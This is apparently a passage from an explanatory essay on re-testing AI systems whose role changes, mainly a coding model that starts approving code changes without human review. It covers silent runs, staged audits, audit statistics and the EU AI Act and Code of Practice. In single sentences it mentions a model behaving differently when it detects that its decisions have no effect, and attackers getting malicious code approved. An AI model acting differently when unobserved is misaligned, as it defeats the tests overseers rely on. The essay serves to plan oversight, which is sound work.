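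The company should list the changes that count as a new role before a deadline gives anyone a reason to argue that a change is minor. The list should include new permissions, a new group of users, a new model version and the removal of a reviewer. It should also include signs that the role has drifted without anyone deciding to change it, such as shorter review times, which are easy to measure. If the median review falls from ten minutes to one, the official role is the same, but much of the human check has probably disappeared, as may have happened with older mammography software.

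It can then go through its old results one by one.

| Old result | Does it apply to the new role? |
|---|---|
| Share of the model's code that passes automated tests | Only to code the model writes, not to its judgment of other code |
| Share of its suggestions that engineers accepted | No, because engineers filtered out the bad ones |
| Faults per 1,000 finished changes | No, because engineers had already removed some faults |
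| Share of known faults it found in a standalone test | Partly, if the test used the same rule for approval and similar changes |
| Security tests with read-only permissions | No, because the model can now alter the shared code |

### Running the model unseen

In a silent run, the model records whether it would approve each change, but its decisions have no effect and engineers still review everything. The decisions must stay hidden, because engineers might otherwise read the approved changes less carefully, as radiologists in PRAIM may have done with scans tagged "normal".

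Here is what two months of the silent run might produce:

| | Model would approve | Model would refer to an engineer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer finds a harmful fault | 9 | 191 | 200 |
| Engineer finds none | 11,991 | 7,809 | 19,800 |
| Total | 12,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

The model had nine net misses (faults that engineers caught and the model would have let through), or 0.75 per 1,000 approvals. If the company's limit is 1 per 1,000, these data don't show that the model meets it, because they are also compatible with a true rate of about 1.3 per 1,000.

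The nine cases are worth reading individually. If seven of them involved changes to the company's database, the company could bar the model from approving such changes. The company would then need fresh data to test the narrower role, because it would have chosen the rule after seeing the failures.

The company should also estimate how many harmful changes its existing review lets through, since engineers miss faults too. It can do this by having a random sample of approved changes reviewed again more carefully. If the existing review lets through 2 harmful changes per 1,000, a limit of 1 per 1,000 would hold the model to a stricter standard than the staff. That limit may still be right, but the company should know it is stricter when choosing it.

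A silent run can't show how people will adapt. Once engineers know that small changes skip review, they may split a large, risky change into pieces that each look harmless. They could do this without bad intent, just to avoid waiting. The model may also behave differently in a silent run if there are signs that its decisions have no effect.

### Moving in stages and auditing

Some problems will therefore appear only after the model actually starts approving changes, so the company should move in stages. It could begin with documentation and internal tools, where it can undo a mistake in minutes, then add one product team, then others. Before each stage, it should decide how many audits it needs and what result would lead it to return the work to engineers.

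Audits from one stage don't automatically count towards the next. A record of approving 3,000 documentation changes without harm is very little evidence that a model can safely approve changes to payment code. Relying on that record repeats the mistake of using second-reader results to justify rule-out, and it's easy to do when a dashboard adds all the approvals together.

Auditors should read a random sample of the changes the model approves, mixed in with ordinary reviews so that they can't tell which ones it approved. At first, they should read the sample before those changes go live. If the company samples 10 percent of approvals, it would audit 600 changes a month. At ten minutes per review, the audit would take 100 hours a month, and not reviewing the other 5,400 changes would save 900 hours.

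### What 3,000 clean audits can miss

If 3,000 random audits find no harmful changes, the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful changes is below 1 per 1,000, by the 3/n rule used earlier for missed cancers. At 600 audits a month, this takes five months. If the auditors find one harmful change, the company needs about 4,750 audits in total to support the same claim.

The company would approve 72,000 changes a year, so a rate just under the limit would still allow about 72 harmful ones. That may be acceptable if the typical harm is a broken button, but it would be terrible if each one leaked customer records.

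| True rate of harmful approvals | Chance that 3,000 audits find none | Harmful approvals per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 72 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 36 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | fewer than 1 |

The last row is the most worrying if the rare failure would be a disaster. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean audits, or more than four years of reading every approved change, so random audits can't show it. The company would do better to keep the model away from code where one mistake could be catastrophic, such as payments and access controls, and to make other changes easy to reverse.

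Auditors also find only the harm they can recognise. If they catch a share s of the harmful changes they read, the upper limit after n clean audits becomes 3/(n × s). If s is 50 percent, the limit after 3,000 clean audits is 2 per 1,000. The company can estimate s by planting changes with known faults among those being audited, although planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones. If it uses a second AI model as the auditor, that model may miss the same faults as the first.

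A simple random sample of all approvals gives a valid limit for the period it covers, even if every harmful change came from one team. But companies often audit whatever is convenient, such as everything from a few projects. Suppose a company takes 30 audits from each of 100 randomly chosen projects, and harmful changes tend to occur in the same projects. The usual correction for this clustering divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of audits per project and ρ measures how similar changes within a project are. With ρ at 0.1, the 3,000 audits provide only as much information as about 770 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 4 per 1,000.

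Harm can also cluster in time, and then even a perfect random sample of the past may not predict the future. If bursts of harmful approvals happen once a year on average, a five-month period has about a two in three chance of containing none. An attacker who discovers how to get malicious code approved could raise the rate overnight. A model update could too, so a new version also counts as a new role.

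### Changed purpose under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with some changes of this kind. Its strictest requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which include software for ranking job applicants and safety components of certain regulated products. The "provider", usually the maker, has to show that the system meets them. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another organisation becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. This applies to general-purpose AI systems too, so a company that turned an ordinary chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would take on the provider's duties.

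Amendments in 2026 spelled out that the original maker must give the new provider technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing and validation. A deployer would need much of this to re-evaluate the system properly. But the maker doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

Makers may not be able to avoid responsibility altogether through small print. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as intended for high-risk uses if its maker presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. The guidelines concern how to classify the maker's own product,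 so they don't directly settle when a maker may refuse to help.

None of these duties applies yet. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date when the amendments entered into force, but they also postponed most of the high-risk rules, including Article 25. The official text on EUR-Lex sets these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring |
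| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Once Article 25 applies, makers can face fines for failing to cooperate. Other high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

Article 25 is also poorly suited to changes of position, because it depends on risk categories instead of on who can catch an error. The coding model would usually stay outside the high-risk category after it started approving changes, so its new role would create no duties under this article. A mammography tool will typically be high-risk already, so moving it to rule-out would create duties under the article only if the move counts as a "substantial modification", which is unclear if the hospital leaves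 the software unchanged. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a European regulation think tank, adds that the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine.

### When developers have to reassess a model

The EU has a separate, voluntary code for the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer has to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release. The report explains why the model's "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, are acceptable, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Listing these conditions is close to the second step of the procedure above.

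The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include:

- changes in the model's abilities, including through access to more tools
- changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- serious incidents or near misses
- developments that undermine the external validity of earlier evaluations, meaning how well their results apply elsewhere

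An update requires a full new risk assessment, but the developer can reuse the parts of the old one that are still appropriate. The most capable models also need an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. A fixed schedule can catch gradual drift that no single event would reveal, but it takes safety staff away from other work when little has changed.

The timing rules are weaker for a change of role than for a change to the model. A developer that deliberately changes a model has to finish the assessment before releasing the new version. If only the use has changed, the developer should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the change. The model could therefore be working in its new role throughout the reassessment.

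The code leaves much of the detail to each developer's own safety framework, which sets trigger points for lighter checks between full assessments. The suggested triggers include time, computing power, user access and the model's "affordances" (roughly, what its tools and permissions let it do), but not the removal of a human reviewer. Two developers could both follow the code, and only one might re-test its model when engineers stop reading the software it approves.

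Internal use matters because AI companies are heavy users of coding models. Developers' frameworks must cover the models they use themselves as well as those they sell, and their reports must describe any use of a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the code's fixed deadline for the first full assessment is the model's release, so a developer that judged the risks acceptable could let an unreleased model approve internal code after lighter checks.

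Outsiders may find it hard to see how developers apply these rules, because the code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Practice is also still developing. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the code's signatories met the AI Office in July 2026 to discuss how to implement specific measures. The code also covers only large-scale risks, so a single company's bad experience with automatic approval would rarely lead to an update.

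### Too many roles to test

A general-purpose model can take on thousands of roles, and nobody can run a silent trial for each one before release. Salaudeen and colleagues consider it intractable to build a tailored evaluation for every claim, which is partly why they focus on what existing evidence can support.

Developers can instead test by class of role, grouping uses by who can catch an error and whether they can undo it.

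| Class of role | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A person reads all of the model's output | How well people decide with it, especially when it is wrong |
| A person reads only what the model flags | Harm among the items it passes |
| Nobody checks first, but the action is easy to reverse | How often harm occurs, and how quickly people notice and undo it |
| Nobody checks first, and the action is hard to reverse | The worst plausible failures, in a sealed environment |

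This makes the work manageable and tells a deployer which results to look for. It is still a compromise, because doctors and members of the public can both read everything a model writes but won't catch the same mistakes. Passing the test for an unsupervised role also doesn't show that a tool will work in a supervised one. A deployer should treat results from the right class as a starting point and check how far its own users and tasks differ from those tested. If they differ only slightly, a small local test may be enough.

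### Uses that developers can't see

A developer often doesn't know what its customers do with a model, especially if they can download it and run it themselves. Under the code of practice, developers have to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback and looking for patterns in public software repositories. But they only have to describe what they know about how other companies have built a model into their systems.

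It makes sense to split the work between the developer and the deployer. The developer knows the model's failure modes and can offer tools for silent runs and logging. The deployer knows the role, has the real cases and controls whether a person reads the output, so it is better placed to judge when the role has changed and to run the silent trial and the audits. The testing guidelines and Article 25 both lend some support to this split, since each gives new responsibilities to whoever introduces the new use.

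The weakness of this arrangement is that a small clinic or a five-person firm can't audit 600 changes a month, as a large software company can. Small deployers could pool their audits if they use the same version of a model in nearly the same role. Otherwise, they may be better off keeping the tool in a role that somebody has already tested.

### The cost of waiting

When the new role is better than the old one, re-testing delays the benefit. In the coding example, engineers lose about 1,000 hours for each month of delay. In medicine, patients may wait longer, or screening may find fewer cancers, as it did in the control group of MASAI.

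Much of the procedure takes less extra work than it seems, however. Engineers would do the reviews in a silent run anyway, and the company doesn't need to repeat tests that still apply. Staging also lets the company get part of the tool's benefit before the full rollout. Where mistakes are minor and easy to undo, a company could reasonably skip most of the silent run and start with a small, heavily audited first stage.

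The delay objection is strongest when audits are long and models change quickly. If a developer releases a new version every three months, one will always arrive before a five-month audit finishes. The company could save the 20,000 changes from its silent run and test each new version on them, which might take a few hours. If the new version approved more than nine of the 200 changes with known faults, the company would have an early warning. This test would miss new kinds of failure, and it would be less useful if the developer trained the model on similar cases. The company would still need to audit live approvals, and it could stay on an older version until it had done enough of these audits.
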